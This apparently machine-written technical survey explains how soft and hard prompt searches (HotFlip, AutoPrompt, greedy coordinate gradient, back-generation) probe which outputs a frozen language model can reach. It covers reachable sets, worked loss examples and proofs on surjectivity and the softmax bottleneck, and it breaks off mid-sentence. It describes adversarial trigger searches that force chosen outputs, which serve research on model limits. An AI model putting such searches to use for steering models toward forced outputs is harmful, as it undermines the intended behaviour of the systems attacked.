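# Soft and hard prompt tuning as probes of what a frozen language model can output

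## What it means to ask which outputs a frozen model can produce

A language model is a function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called weights, and a current model has billions of them. If nobody changes the weights afterwards, the model is frozen, and only its input, the prompt, can vary. Rewording a question can bring a very different answer. Prompt tuning automates the rewording with a program that adjusts the prompt step by step until the frozen model's output is as close as possible to a target that a researcher has chosen.

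Researchers first wrote such programs to fool models or to adapt them to new tasks with little effort. More recently, they have used them to test what a model can output. They reason that a model can produce an output if and only if some input brings it about. This is correct, but what such a test shows depends heavily on which inputs are allowed, what counts as the output, and how one could establish that no input works.

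### From a prompt to a probability for every token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole computation as pseudocode. Given a prompt such as "The cat sat on the", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments such as "ing" or "pre", and single characters. The set of all tokens is the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models have about three times as many. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the embeddings alone do not encode word order.

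The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. The main component of each layer is attention, the step in which the positions exchange information. Every position computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of the positions up to and including its own. It then takes in a mixture of their value vectors, weighted by how well query and key match. After the last layer there is one vector per position, but only the vector at the final position bears directly on what comes next, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, point out. This is the last hidden vector. The model multiplies it by one more matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q:

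q(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 0.69, 0 and 0, the exponentials are roughly 2, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The same calculation over the full vocabulary gives the next-token distribution. In the smallest GPT-2, 768 numbers determine all 50,257 probabilities, which limits the distributions the model can produce.

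To generate text, the model needs a rule for choosing a token from the distribution. It can sample one at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the end of the input, and the model runs again. Most of the definitions below assume greedy decoding because it gives exactly one output for each prompt.

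### Entropy and KL divergence

Some experiments aim at a single token and others at the whole next-token distribution. For the latter one needs a way to describe a distribution and a way to measure a miss. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, use entropy for the description and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the miss:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

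The target distribution is p, and the distribution the model returns is q. Entropy and KL divergence are both measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "red", "green" and "blue", and the target gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, a little under the maximum for three tokens, which is 1.58. Two prompts, A and B, then give these results:

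| | red | green | blue | Entropy (bits) | KL from target (bits) | Greedy token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 | red |
| Prompt A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 | green |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | red |

For prompt A the divergence is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.25 × log ½ + 0.25 × log 1 = 0.25. Prompt A's output has the same entropy as the target but a different distribution, so entropy alone does not identify a distribution. Prompt B has a higher KL divergence than A, but it yields the right token under greedy decoding. A researcher who wants the word "red" would count only B as a success, while one who wants the target distribution would prefer A. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and swapping target and output lowers the value for B from 0.32 to 0.28.

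### Hard prompts and soft prompts

A hard prompt consists only of tokens from the vocabulary, though it need not be readable. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) made the automatic search for such prompts widely known with *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model to the same kind of output whatever text they accompany. One trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", made a classifier label most favourable film reviews negative when placed in front of them. They wanted partly to expose a weakness and partly to analyse models. They argued that because a trigger does not depend on any particular input, it reveals general patterns that a model has learned.

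A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that are the same size as token embeddings but can take any value, so they don't have to correspond to tokens. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) placed such vectors before the embedded text, ran the combined sequence through the frozen model, and adjusted only the new vectors. The aim was to store fewer numbers for each task. Fine-tuning, the usual way to fit a model to a task, changes all the weights, so each task required its own copy of the model, which was 11 billion numbers for the largest model in the paper. A soft prompt of five vectors required 20,480. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) adds that one shared model can then serve many tasks at once, with a different prompt attached to each input.

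Each token's embedding is a vector of the right size for a soft prompt, so every hard prompt is also a soft prompt of the same length. Soft prompts of a given length can therefore produce any output that hard prompts of that length can. The converse does not hold, because the number of hard prompts of a given length is finite (about 10^47 for ten tokens in GPT-2), whereas soft prompts form a continuum. A result obtained with soft prompts therefore doesn't show that a user could get the same result by typing a prompt.

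### The reachable set

The idea that lets us use these searches as measurements comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can steer a system. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews how control theory and research on language models draw on each other. The ways to steer a model that it covers include optimising the input, editing the parameters and intervening in the activations.

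Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, defined the reachable set of a language model as the set of complete sentences it can generate from a given starting token. Taken literally, this admits too much. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under random sampling every text has some chance of appearing after every prompt. Soatto and colleagues therefore added a threshold and counted only sentences whose probability reaches it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, removed the problem by assuming greedy decoding. In their version there is a fixed text x₀, which the experimenter does not control, and a prompt u of at most k tokens, which in their experiments goes in front of it. The reachable set is then

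Rᵏ(x₀) = { y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model continue u + x₀ with y }.

A frozen model can produce an output y if some prompt makes the model generate y. Writing y directly into the output positions does not count. Below, "expressivity" means how large and varied the set of outputs the model can produce is.

A frozen model's reachable set, the outputs that some prompt can make it produce, depends on four choices, including the type of prompt and its maximum length, k. Two studies that differ in any of these choices are measuring different things. Raising k can add outputs to the set but never remove them, so a claim that an output is unreachable is incomplete unless it states the maximum length.

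Whether any prompt can produce a given output may depend on the fixed text that follows the prompt. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) follows control theory in distinguishing reachability, which concerns one starting text, from controllability, which requires that the same outputs be reachable from every starting text. Controllability still allows a different prompt for each text. A universal trigger is a single prompt that must work for all of them, which is a much stronger requirement, so failing to find such a trigger leaves open whether each text has a prompt of its own.

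The question also requires a target, which may be a single token, a whole next-token distribution, a longer text, or an attribute of the text such as its length or formality. A longer text is harder to produce than a single token because one prompt has to produce every token in turn. An attribute is usually easier because many texts share it. Cheng and colleagues make this choice explicit with a readout map, a function that assigns each output the value to be measured. For length, this function can be a single command that counts characters.

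A finite number of hard prompts can produce only a finite number of distributions, so for any model, almost every distribution in the continuum is unreachable if the match must be exact. Cheng and colleagues face the same problem with continuous scores, and accept any value within a stated margin, such as 0.33 ± 0.05. The margin then becomes part of the definition of reachability. They warn that their statistical guarantees do not transfer to another set of inputs, another readout or other starting texts.

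### Whether a prompt exists, whether a search finds it, whether anyone would type it

Once the four choices are made, the weights alone determine whether a suitable prompt exists. Whether a search finds that prompt also depends on the algorithm and the computing time, and whether anyone would ever type it depends on people's behavior. Papers conflate these three questions more often than they should, perhaps because the word "can" covers all of them.

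In practice, the outputs that a prompt search can reach differ from those that ordinary prompts produce. People don't type "zoning tapping fiennes" into a film review, and they can't type a soft prompt at all, because using one takes direct access to the model's input vectors. The prompts that searches find also tend to look odd, and *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that they rely more than natural ones on tokens that are rare in the training data. Conversely, an ordinary forty-word request may produce an output that a search over ten tokens never reaches.

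Soatto and colleagues want to restrict the analysis to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could have written and posted on the internet. They observe that almost all token sequences are gibberish, and that a model's reachable set becomes unpredictable when it is given inputs so unlike anything its training prepared it for. Bhargava and colleagues reject the restriction because it rules out unusual inputs and outputs and makes the results hard to apply. Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. Gibberish is mostly a distraction when forecasting what users will encounter. An analysis of the model's limits has to include it, because a limit that holds only for sensible inputs partly reflects the restriction on inputs rather than the model itself.

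Cheng and colleagues checked that the formality scores they requested from three small models were reachable with some input. When they asked for the scores in plain words, without examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns of dialogue. This result is valuable to anyone who prompts that way, but it does not show that the models cannot produce the missing outputs.

### A found prompt proves something, a failed search does not

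Suppose a search returns a prompt that is said to produce the token "red". Anyone with the model can check this by running the prompt. If the model outputs "red", that proves the token is in the reachable set, regardless of how the search worked or how good it was.

Finding a prompt that produces an output proves only that the output is reachable. A prompt that contains a telephone number and an instruction to repeat it will make most chat models output the number, even if it appears nowhere in their training data. The rule against writing the answer in the output's place does not exclude this kind of copying. A reachable output therefore may not reflect knowledge stored in the model, so tests of knowledge need further safeguards.

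A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, note that a search may fail because the input does not exist, because it has a different length, or because the search did not find it. They fed random prompts to a model, kept the output scores, and ran a search to recover the prompts from the scores alone. For the smallest GPT-2, the search recovered 99.9% of the one-token prompts but only 0.2% of the ten-token prompts, even though a solution existed in every case.

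Successful prompts therefore give a lower bound on the reachable set. An upper bound guarantees that some outputs lie outside the set. Establishing one requires either a mathematical proof or a test of every allowed prompt, and testing every prompt is infeasible beyond one or two tokens. Bhargava and colleagues describe their work in these terms, with searches that bound the set from below and a theorem about a single attention layer that bounds it from above. Between the two bounds there is usually a wide range of outputs whose reachability is unknown.

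A failed search can still be evidence that no prompt produces the output, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a prompt when one exists and on how likely one was to exist beforehand. Skapars and colleagues report that their search finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations, and they infer that after an unsuccessful run one can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produces the output. This inference leaves out the prior probability. Suppose the search never reports a prompt that doesn't work. If a working prompt was 50% likely to exist, a failed search lowers that probability to about 9%. If it was 90% likely, a failed search lowers it to about 47%.

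The success rate must also come from comparable cases. Skapars and colleagues measured theirs on outputs that the model had produced from real prompts. A distribution that a researcher made up may be harder for the search to match, even when a prompt for it exists. If so, using the 90% rate would overstate how strongly a failed search indicates that no prompt exists.

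## How soft prompts and hard prompts are searched for

How much a failed search counts as evidence depends on how the search works. Every search tries to find the prompt with the lowest loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. If the target is a whole distribution, the loss is usually the KL divergence. If it is a single token y, the loss is −log q(y), which equals the KL divergence from a target that gives y all the probability. For a longer text, the loss is the sum of −log q over its tokens, with each token scored given the correct earlier tokens. This is called teacher forcing.

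Nearly all the methods also use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number that the search may adjust increases. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model. A search for a soft prompt can use it to make small changes to the numbers that lower the loss. The gradient is only a rough guide for hard prompts, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the search has to replace whole tokens.

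### Soft search

The researcher chooses how many vectors the prompt will have and gives them starting values. The program places them in front of the embedded text, runs the model, computes the loss and sends the gradient back. It then updates only the prompt vectors P:

P ← P − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to P)

The step size η is called the learning rate. The program repeats the loop until the loss stops falling, then often starts again from other random values, or seeds. The weights stay fixed, but the method needs access to them because the gradient has to pass back through every layer to reach the input.

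Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples with a learning rate of 0.3, 300 times the rate they used to tune the model's weights. Wang and colleagues, who aimed at a single next-token distribution, tuned five vectors at a learning rate of 0.1 for at most 500 rounds. They stopped after 20 rounds without improvement and recorded the lowest loss reached.

A prompt for a task has to work on examples that the search never saw, so a prompt that fits the training examples too closely is a failure. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that beyond a certain length their prompts reached a lower training loss but did slightly worse on new texts. In a test of reachability, such overfitting is not a problem, because the researcher wants to know the loss on the chosen target itself.

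A soft prompt's starting values can greatly affect how well it works. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's output labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The labels worked best in the smaller models, but the differences vanished in the largest, which had 11 billion weights. Li and Liang found that, with few training examples, starting from real words worked better than starting from random values, even when the words had nothing to do with the task ("elephant", "divide").

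Starting a soft prompt from the labels is convenient for adapting a model but complicates measuring what the model can output. Lester and colleagues found that, after training, the labels were often still the tokens nearest to the prompt vectors. A prompt that began as a copy of the desired answer may therefore still contain it, in which case the model may only be repeating its input.

Wang and colleagues found that different random starts could lead to significantly different losses, so they report the lowest loss from several starts. They used five starts for most experiments and 25 for one comparison of hard prompts. That comparison is fair because both kinds of target got 25 starts. However, its losses can't fairly be compared with those from five starts, because the lowest of 25 losses will tend to be lower than the lowest of five even if nothing else has changed.

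*Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the search by changing the loss. The researchers treat the prompt vectors as a cloud of points and track its shape during training. In prompts that worked well, the cloud was compact and had few loops, so they added two terms to the loss. One evens out the distances between each vector and its nearest neighbours, and the other penalises pairs of vectors that are very close together or very far apart. They report faster convergence and better accuracy. Anyone who uses the method for measurement should still report the loss without the added terms, because those terms favour prompts of a certain shape, and the prompt that comes closest to the target may have a different shape.

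### Vectors at the input or at every layer

Two methods are called soft prompting, and they test different things. Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning adds vectors only at the input, and the frozen model computes everything above them. Li and Liang's prefix-tuning also adds positions, but it sets their internal states at every layer. Later positions attend to those states as if they belonged to real tokens.

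In Li and Liang's notation, hᵢ is the full set of activations at position i, meaning the vectors that the model holds there across all its layers. Prefix-tuning defines them as

hᵢ = a row of free parameters, if i is in the prefix,
hᵢ = whatever the frozen model computes from the token at i and the positions before it, otherwise.

In GPT-2 Medium, each of the 24 layers stores a key and a value for every position, with 1,024 numbers in each. Prefix-tuning can therefore adjust 49,152 numbers per prefix position, whereas an input vector has only 1,024. This lets the search create states in the upper layers that no input would produce, which makes prefix-tuning closer to intervening in a model's activations than to prompting it. Success shows what the frozen layers can do with a suitable internal state, but not whether any input leads to that state.

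Li and Liang compared prefix-tuning with training only the input vectors. The task was to turn a small table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, and they scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Prefix-tuning scored 69.7. Training only the input vectors scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Li and Liang conclude that hard prompts are the least expressive, input vectors come next, and prefixes are the most expressive.

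Even without experiments, we know that input vectors can do at least as much as hard prompts, which are a special case of them, and that prefixes can do at least as much as input vectors, because a prefix can copy any states that input vectors produce. The size of the gaps is less certain, because the scores also depend on how well each search did. Li and Liang found that optimising a prefix directly was very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. They stabilised it by training a smaller matrix and passing it through an extra network, which they discarded after training. Lester and colleagues did not need this step for their input vectors.

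The names of soft prompt methods are easy to mix up. Wang and colleagues cite Li and Liang as the source of their soft search, but the search they describe adjusts only the input embeddings, so their results concern input vectors. Adjusting only the input is the right choice for a study of what prompts can elicit. A reader who went by the citation alone would think the search could adjust far more than it did.

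### Estimating the effect of a token swap

A search for a hard prompt has to choose among tokens. The simplest method is to try every token at every position, running the model each time. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 65,000, that takes 650,000 runs to improve one token.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to estimate the effect of a swap with much less computation. One forward and one backward pass together give an estimate for every possible swap. The paper used these estimates to find small edits that would make a character-level news classifier err. In a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the predicted topic from World, at 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, at 95%.

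The estimate treats the loss as a straight slope. Suppose the current token has embedding e, a candidate has embedding e′, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. Then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the largest value because they wanted to raise the loss, but a search for a target output uses the smallest value because the aim is to lower it. Wallace and colleagues applied this score to whole tokens and averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, because their triggers had to work on all of them. Scoring the entire vocabulary at one position requires one dot product per token, which in their experiments took less computation than a single run of the model.

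Swaps that work well individually may not work well together. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions and extends each of them, whereas greedy search keeps only one. With a beam of ten, their attack fooled the news classifier at 90% confidence on more than nine in ten articles, outperforming the greedy version. Wallace and colleagues found that a wider beam added little or nothing when they attacked classifiers, but helped substantially with models that answer questions about a passage.

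A search may end with a token sequence that the tokeniser splits differently once it is written out as text, so the model receives a different prompt. Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger back to text after each swap and retokenised it. They report that this rarely affected triggers of three to six tokens. A study that skips this step measures what token sequences can do, including some that no typed text can produce.

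### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, that the prompt is one token long, and that the loss is

L(x, y) = 2 + x + 0.5x² − 2y + 1.5y²

The current token lies at (0, 0), where the loss is 2 and the gradient is (1, −2). The vocabulary holds three other tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
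| A | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 2) | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate ranks B best by a wide margin, but B is actually the worst token. Its estimated loss is −2, which is impossible for a KL divergence or for −log q(y). The slope at (0, 0) is correct, but it holds only nearby. Along y, the loss falls until y = 2/3 and then rises, and B lies far beyond that point. Token embeddings in a real model are also some distance apart, so a straight-line estimate of the effect of swapping tokens can be badly wrong.

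A search that relied only on the estimate would move to B. The gradient there is (1, 4), and the estimate favours A. At A the gradient is (0, −2), which favours B again, so the search would alternate between A and B forever. Running the model on all three candidates prevents this by giving their true losses, which are 1.5, 4 and 3. The search then moves to A and stays there, because no other token has a lower loss.

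Soft search can reach a lower loss than hard search. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step leads to (−0.3, 0.6), where the loss is 1.09, and the second lowers the loss to 0.95. The lowest point is (−1, 2/3), with a loss of about 0.83. No token lies there, so no hard prompt of length one can match it. With a learning rate of 1, which is too large, the loss instead rises to 3.5 after one step and 11.5 after two.

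The loss in this example is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and a soft search with a small enough learning rate reaches that point from any start. A real language model's loss can have many separate low points, so where the search ends can depend on the seed.

### Re-scoring the candidates

Most hard searches now use the estimate only to make a shortlist. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) searched for prompts for models that fill in a blank in a text. At each step, their search takes the k tokens with the best estimates at one position, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that makes the right answer most probable. This takes k extra runs per step, and they tried k between 10 and 100. Their formula leaves out the old embedding e, which doesn't change the ranking because e adds the same amount to the score of every candidate at that position.

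Shin and colleagues also used separate examples to produce the shortlist, choose among the candidates, select the prompt to return, and measure its accuracy. For film reviews, the prompt they found for the model RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed between the review and the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand. This search, including the trials of different settings, took two days on eight graphics processors.

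A longer shortlist makes the search less dependent on the estimate. In the worked example, a shortlist of one would contain only B, and the search would either accept a worse token or keep the current one. Wallace and colleagues re-scored between 20 and 100 candidates and found that more candidates greatly improved their triggers.

Greedy coordinate gradient, a later development of AutoPrompt, considers all positions of the prompt in each round. Bhargava and colleagues used it to test whether a prompt could make a model continue a snippet of Wikipedia with a chosen token. Suppose the fixed text is "The cat sat on the" and the target is "piano". The search then runs as follows:

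1. Fill the prompt with random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient for every prompt position, and list the 128 most promising replacements at each.
3. Make 768 copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all the copies and keep the one that gives "piano" the highest probability.
5. Go back to step 2, for 34 rounds in total.

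Each search runs the model about 26,000 times, which took two minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights. For a ten-token prompt, the lists hold 1,280 possible swaps, so each round tests at most 60% of them. In the algorithm as Bhargava and colleagues print it, the best copy replaces the current prompt even when it is worse, and the search returns the last prompt rather than the best one. This may help the search move past a prompt that no single swap improves, but it can also lose a good prompt it had already found. Keeping a record of the best prompt so far takes no extra runs of the model.

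Not every recent study re-scores its candidates. The hard search that Wang and colleagues describe moves through the prompt from left to right, puts the token with the best estimate in each position, and repeats until the loss settles. They mention no step for running several candidates through the model before choosing one. Their method would still have found A on the second move of the worked example, because they record the lowest loss reached during the search. Such luck is less certain with five positions and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Some of the gap they report between hard and soft prompts may therefore come from the weaker search, and re-scoring the hard candidates would show how much.

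### Building very short prompts backwards

For prompts of up to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues got better results without using gradients. Their method, greedy back-generation, first tries every token in the vocabulary as a one-token prompt and keeps the one that makes the target most probable. It then tries every token in front of that one, keeps the best pair, and so on. Each added token took one to four minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model.

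Back-generation finds a three-token prompt in three passes through the vocabulary, which takes about 200,000 runs for a vocabulary of 65,000. Trying all three-token prompts would take more than 10^14 runs. But back-generation never revisits a choice, so it misses the best pair if that pair doesn't contain the best single token.

For one-token prompts, the search is exhaustive, so its failure can prove that no such prompt makes the model output the target. The proof requires the program to check the most probable token for every prompt it tries, which takes no further runs. Without this check, the search can miss a prompt that works, because it keeps the prompt that gives the target the highest probability, while greedy decoding outputs the target only if it is more probable than every other token. Suppose one prompt gives "piano" a probability of 0.40 and "mat" 0.45, and another gives "piano"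 0.30 and no other token more than 0.10. The search keeps the first prompt and the model outputs "mat", although the second prompt would have produced "piano".

Bhargava and colleagues combined the two methods, using back-generation for prompt lengths one to three and greedy coordinate gradient for lengths four, six, eight and ten. They stopped at the first prompt that worked. If the search found none, the program returned "Failed to establish reachability".

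### Turning vectors into tokens

Another approach is to run a soft search and replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. Doing this only once, at the end, works poorly. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this made an effective soft prompt much worse. Its own method replaces the vectors after every step, so that each gradient is computed on a prompt made of real tokens.

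The learning rate then becomes critical. In the worked example, a step from (0, 0) at a rate of 0.3 ends at (−0.3, 0.6). The nearest token is still the current one, so the projection undoes the step and the search never moves. At a rate of 0.6, the search moves to B, where the loss is 4, and from there to A. Shi and colleagues tried rates from 0.3 to 10.

They also added random noise to each step and reduced it during the search. The noise can move a vector past the point where the projection would pull it back. With ten-token prompts for classifying film reviews, noise made the prompts more varied but not better. The best prompt reached 89.6% accuracy with noise and 90.2% without. They wanted variety because it gave them many working prompts to compare. They also added a term to the loss to make the prompts readable.

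Shi and colleagues call their version without noise "AutoPrompt SGD", but it projects vectors instead of re-scoring a shortlist of swaps as AutoPrompt does. Wallace and colleagues also tried projection and found that it converged more slowly than the swap estimate. Bhargava and colleagues judged that neither of two related methods, PEZ and GBDA, matched greedy coordinate gradient. PEZ also optimises embeddings with the gradient, while GBDA adjusts a set of token probabilities at each position.

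A prompt can also mix hard and soft positions. Wang and colleagues split their five positions into hard ones, which they update with the swap estimate, and soft ones, which they update with the gradient. The loss fell as they made more of the positions soft. Such hybrids help show how much making each position soft contributes to the gap between hard and soft prompts. The hybrid searches were also among the most dependent on the random start, so a single run is weak evidence about a hybrid's limits.

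### Access, cost and the meaning of failure

The methods differ in what they need, what they cost, and what remains possible after they have failed:

| Search | Needs | Main cost | Still possible after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft search | Weights, gradients, and control of the input vectors | One forward and one backward pass per step | Another start or learning rate would have worked |
| Swap estimate alone | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per update, plus a dot product per token | The estimate misjudged a good swap |
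| Swap estimate with re-scoring | Weights and gradients | The same, plus a forward pass per candidate | A better prompt needs several changes at once |
| Back-generation | Next-token probabilities | One forward pass per vocabulary token, for each prompt token | From two tokens on, nearly all combinations are untested |
| Projection at every step | Weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step, plus a search for the nearest token | The steps were too short to leave the starting token |

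Only back-generation would work on a model whose weights are secret, and only if the provider returned the probability of the target token. The other methods require an open model or the developer's cooperation.

A hard search with re-scoring usually stops at a prompt that no single token swap improves, but that prompt may still be far from the best. If a good prompt needs two tokens together and each is useless without the other, no sequence of single improvements leads to it. Beam search only reduces this problem, and finding the best hard prompt is intractable in general.

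More restarts improve the chance of finding a working prompt, but they help less when runs fail for a shared reason. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time and runs fail independently, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time. Lester and colleagues found a case where the failures were evidently related. They tested soft prompts on versions of T5 that had been trained only to fill gaps in text, with targets that always began with a special marker. On many tasks the three middle-sized models never produced a valid label and scored 0%, while the smallest model did better. The results hardly varied over three runs, so the failure was systematic. We cannot tell from this agreement whether no suitable prompt existed or all three runs got stuck in the same way.

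How much restarts differ also depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that all their restarts ended at a similar loss and concluded that many effective triggers exist. Wang and colleagues, who targeted exact distributions, found large differences between restarts. When only a few prompts can reach a target, the result depends much more on where the search starts, and failures on these targets most need explaining.

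Because every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, Li and Liang treat the score of their input vectors as an upper bound on what hard prompts could achieve. Strictly, this bound holds for the best possible soft prompt, which a search may not find. A soft search with a poor starting point can do worse than a good hard prompt.

A simple safeguard is to start the soft search from the best hard prompt available. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes several methods that start this way, though they are meant to improve task performance. If the program keeps the prompt with the lowest loss found so far, the soft result can't be worse than the hard one. In the worked example, a soft search that starts from A moves straight along y and lowers the loss from 1.5 to 0.83. If soft searches from the best hard prompt and from many other starting points all stay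 far from a target, this is evidence that hard prompts of the same length can't reach it either. A failed hard search gives no comparable evidence about soft prompts.

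## What has been proved about continuous prompts and the output layer

A proof can sometimes show that no prompt produces a given output, which a failed search cannot do. It can also guarantee that an input exists even if no search has found it. Proofs about continuous prompts, whose vectors can take any value, show that a transformer's layers can produce any vector if the experimenter controls their whole input. They also show that the output layer can turn these vectors into only a small part of all possible next-token distributions.

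### The fixed-point proof

A function is surjective if it can produce every point of its output space from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for the pre-normalised residual layer, the component that most current language models repeat dozens of times. Such a layer brings a copy of its input vector x to a standard size, passes the copy through a function f, and adds the result to the original x:

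g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here f is attention or a small neural network. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of the origin, however long x is. Since f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) is also at most some constant M, so the layer can move a vector by at most M.

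Suppose we want the output y. We need an x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y, which we can rewrite as

x = y − f(LN(x)).

We write F(x) for the right-hand side and look for a fixed point of F, a vector that F leaves unchanged. The length of F(x) is at most the length of y plus M, so F maps the ball with that radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that every continuous function from a ball into itself has a fixed point, so a suitable x exists for every y.

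In one dimension, suppose the layer adds 2 sin x to its input x, which changes x by at most 2, and the target output is 5. The output is 3.28 at x = 3 and 8.31 at x = 7. Because the output varies continuously with x, it must equal 5 somewhere in between, and it does at about x = 5.85. Brouwer's theorem proves that such an input also exists in 768 dimensions.

Jiang and Haghtalab extend the result to a whole text by treating its n vectors as one long vector and repeating the proof. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and a small network, both in the form above, so each block is surjective. A stack of blocks is also surjective, because every target has an input to the last block that produces it, that input becomes the target for the block below, and so on down to the embeddings. The proof only requires the normalisation to be continuous and bounded, so it also covers RMSNorm,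 a simpler variant that many recent models use.

The result can fail without the normalisation and the added x. Jiang and Haghtalab show that attention on its own cannot reach a large region of outputs for many settings of its weights, and neither can small two-layer networks.

The proof holds for every continuous f, so it applies to a network with random weights as much as to a trained one. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that even the identity function, which returns its input, is surjective. We therefore can't infer anything about what a model has learned from surjectivity.

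### What the experimenter has to control

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the theory on GPT-2 with 20 sentences of up to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it cannot have seen the news sentences in training. Their program went through the positions from left to right. At each one, it started from a vector of zeros and ran 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the last layer's output close to a target vector for the desired word. It succeeded for all 45 texts, taking about ten seconds per token.

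They urge caution in inferring from a model's output that a text was in its training data, especially when the input is unusual. This is right, but the demonstration is far from ordinary generation. The program set a separate input vector of 768 numbers for every output token and read the sentence off all the positions together, so GPT-2 never continued from a token it had generated. The demonstration therefore does not show that the sentence is in the reachable set defined earlier.

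Jiang and Haghtalab state this limit, and they prove that surjectivity fails once the model's output becomes its next input. Each block moves a vector by a limited amount, so the whole stack moves it by at most some constant C. If the output vector b₁ is the next input, no prompt can make the next output b₂ lie further than C from b₁. Real language models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead of b₁, so each later output vector lies within C of the embedding of the token before it.

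This bound also shows which soft prompts the theorem covers. If the soft prompt comes at the end of the input, the output at the last position is the prompt's last vector plus a bounded term. Brouwer's theorem then applies with all the other positions held fixed, so changing that vector alone can make the blocks produce any vector there. But Lester and colleagues, like most people who tune soft prompts, put the prompt in front of a fixed text. The last position then holds the embedding of a fixed token, and the output there stays within C of that embedding. C may be so large that this rules out little of interest, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a suitable prompt exists.

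Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that a suitable input exists. The proof does not provide an efficient way to find that input, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that some outputs may need very long or unusual vectors.

### The softmax bottleneck

Even if a prompt could produce every hidden vector, the model could not produce every next-token distribution. The output layer holds one weight vector per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden vector. The hidden vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so the logits cannot vary independently.

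Suppose the hidden vector is a single number h, and the tokens "red", "green" and "blue" have output weights 1, 0 and −1. Their logits are h, 0 and −h. If h is positive, red is the most probable token, and if h is negative, blue is. At h = 0 all three are equally probable. Green can never be the single most probable token, and its probability never exceeds one third.

Now let the target distribution be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Using natural logarithms, which give the KL divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the divergence is

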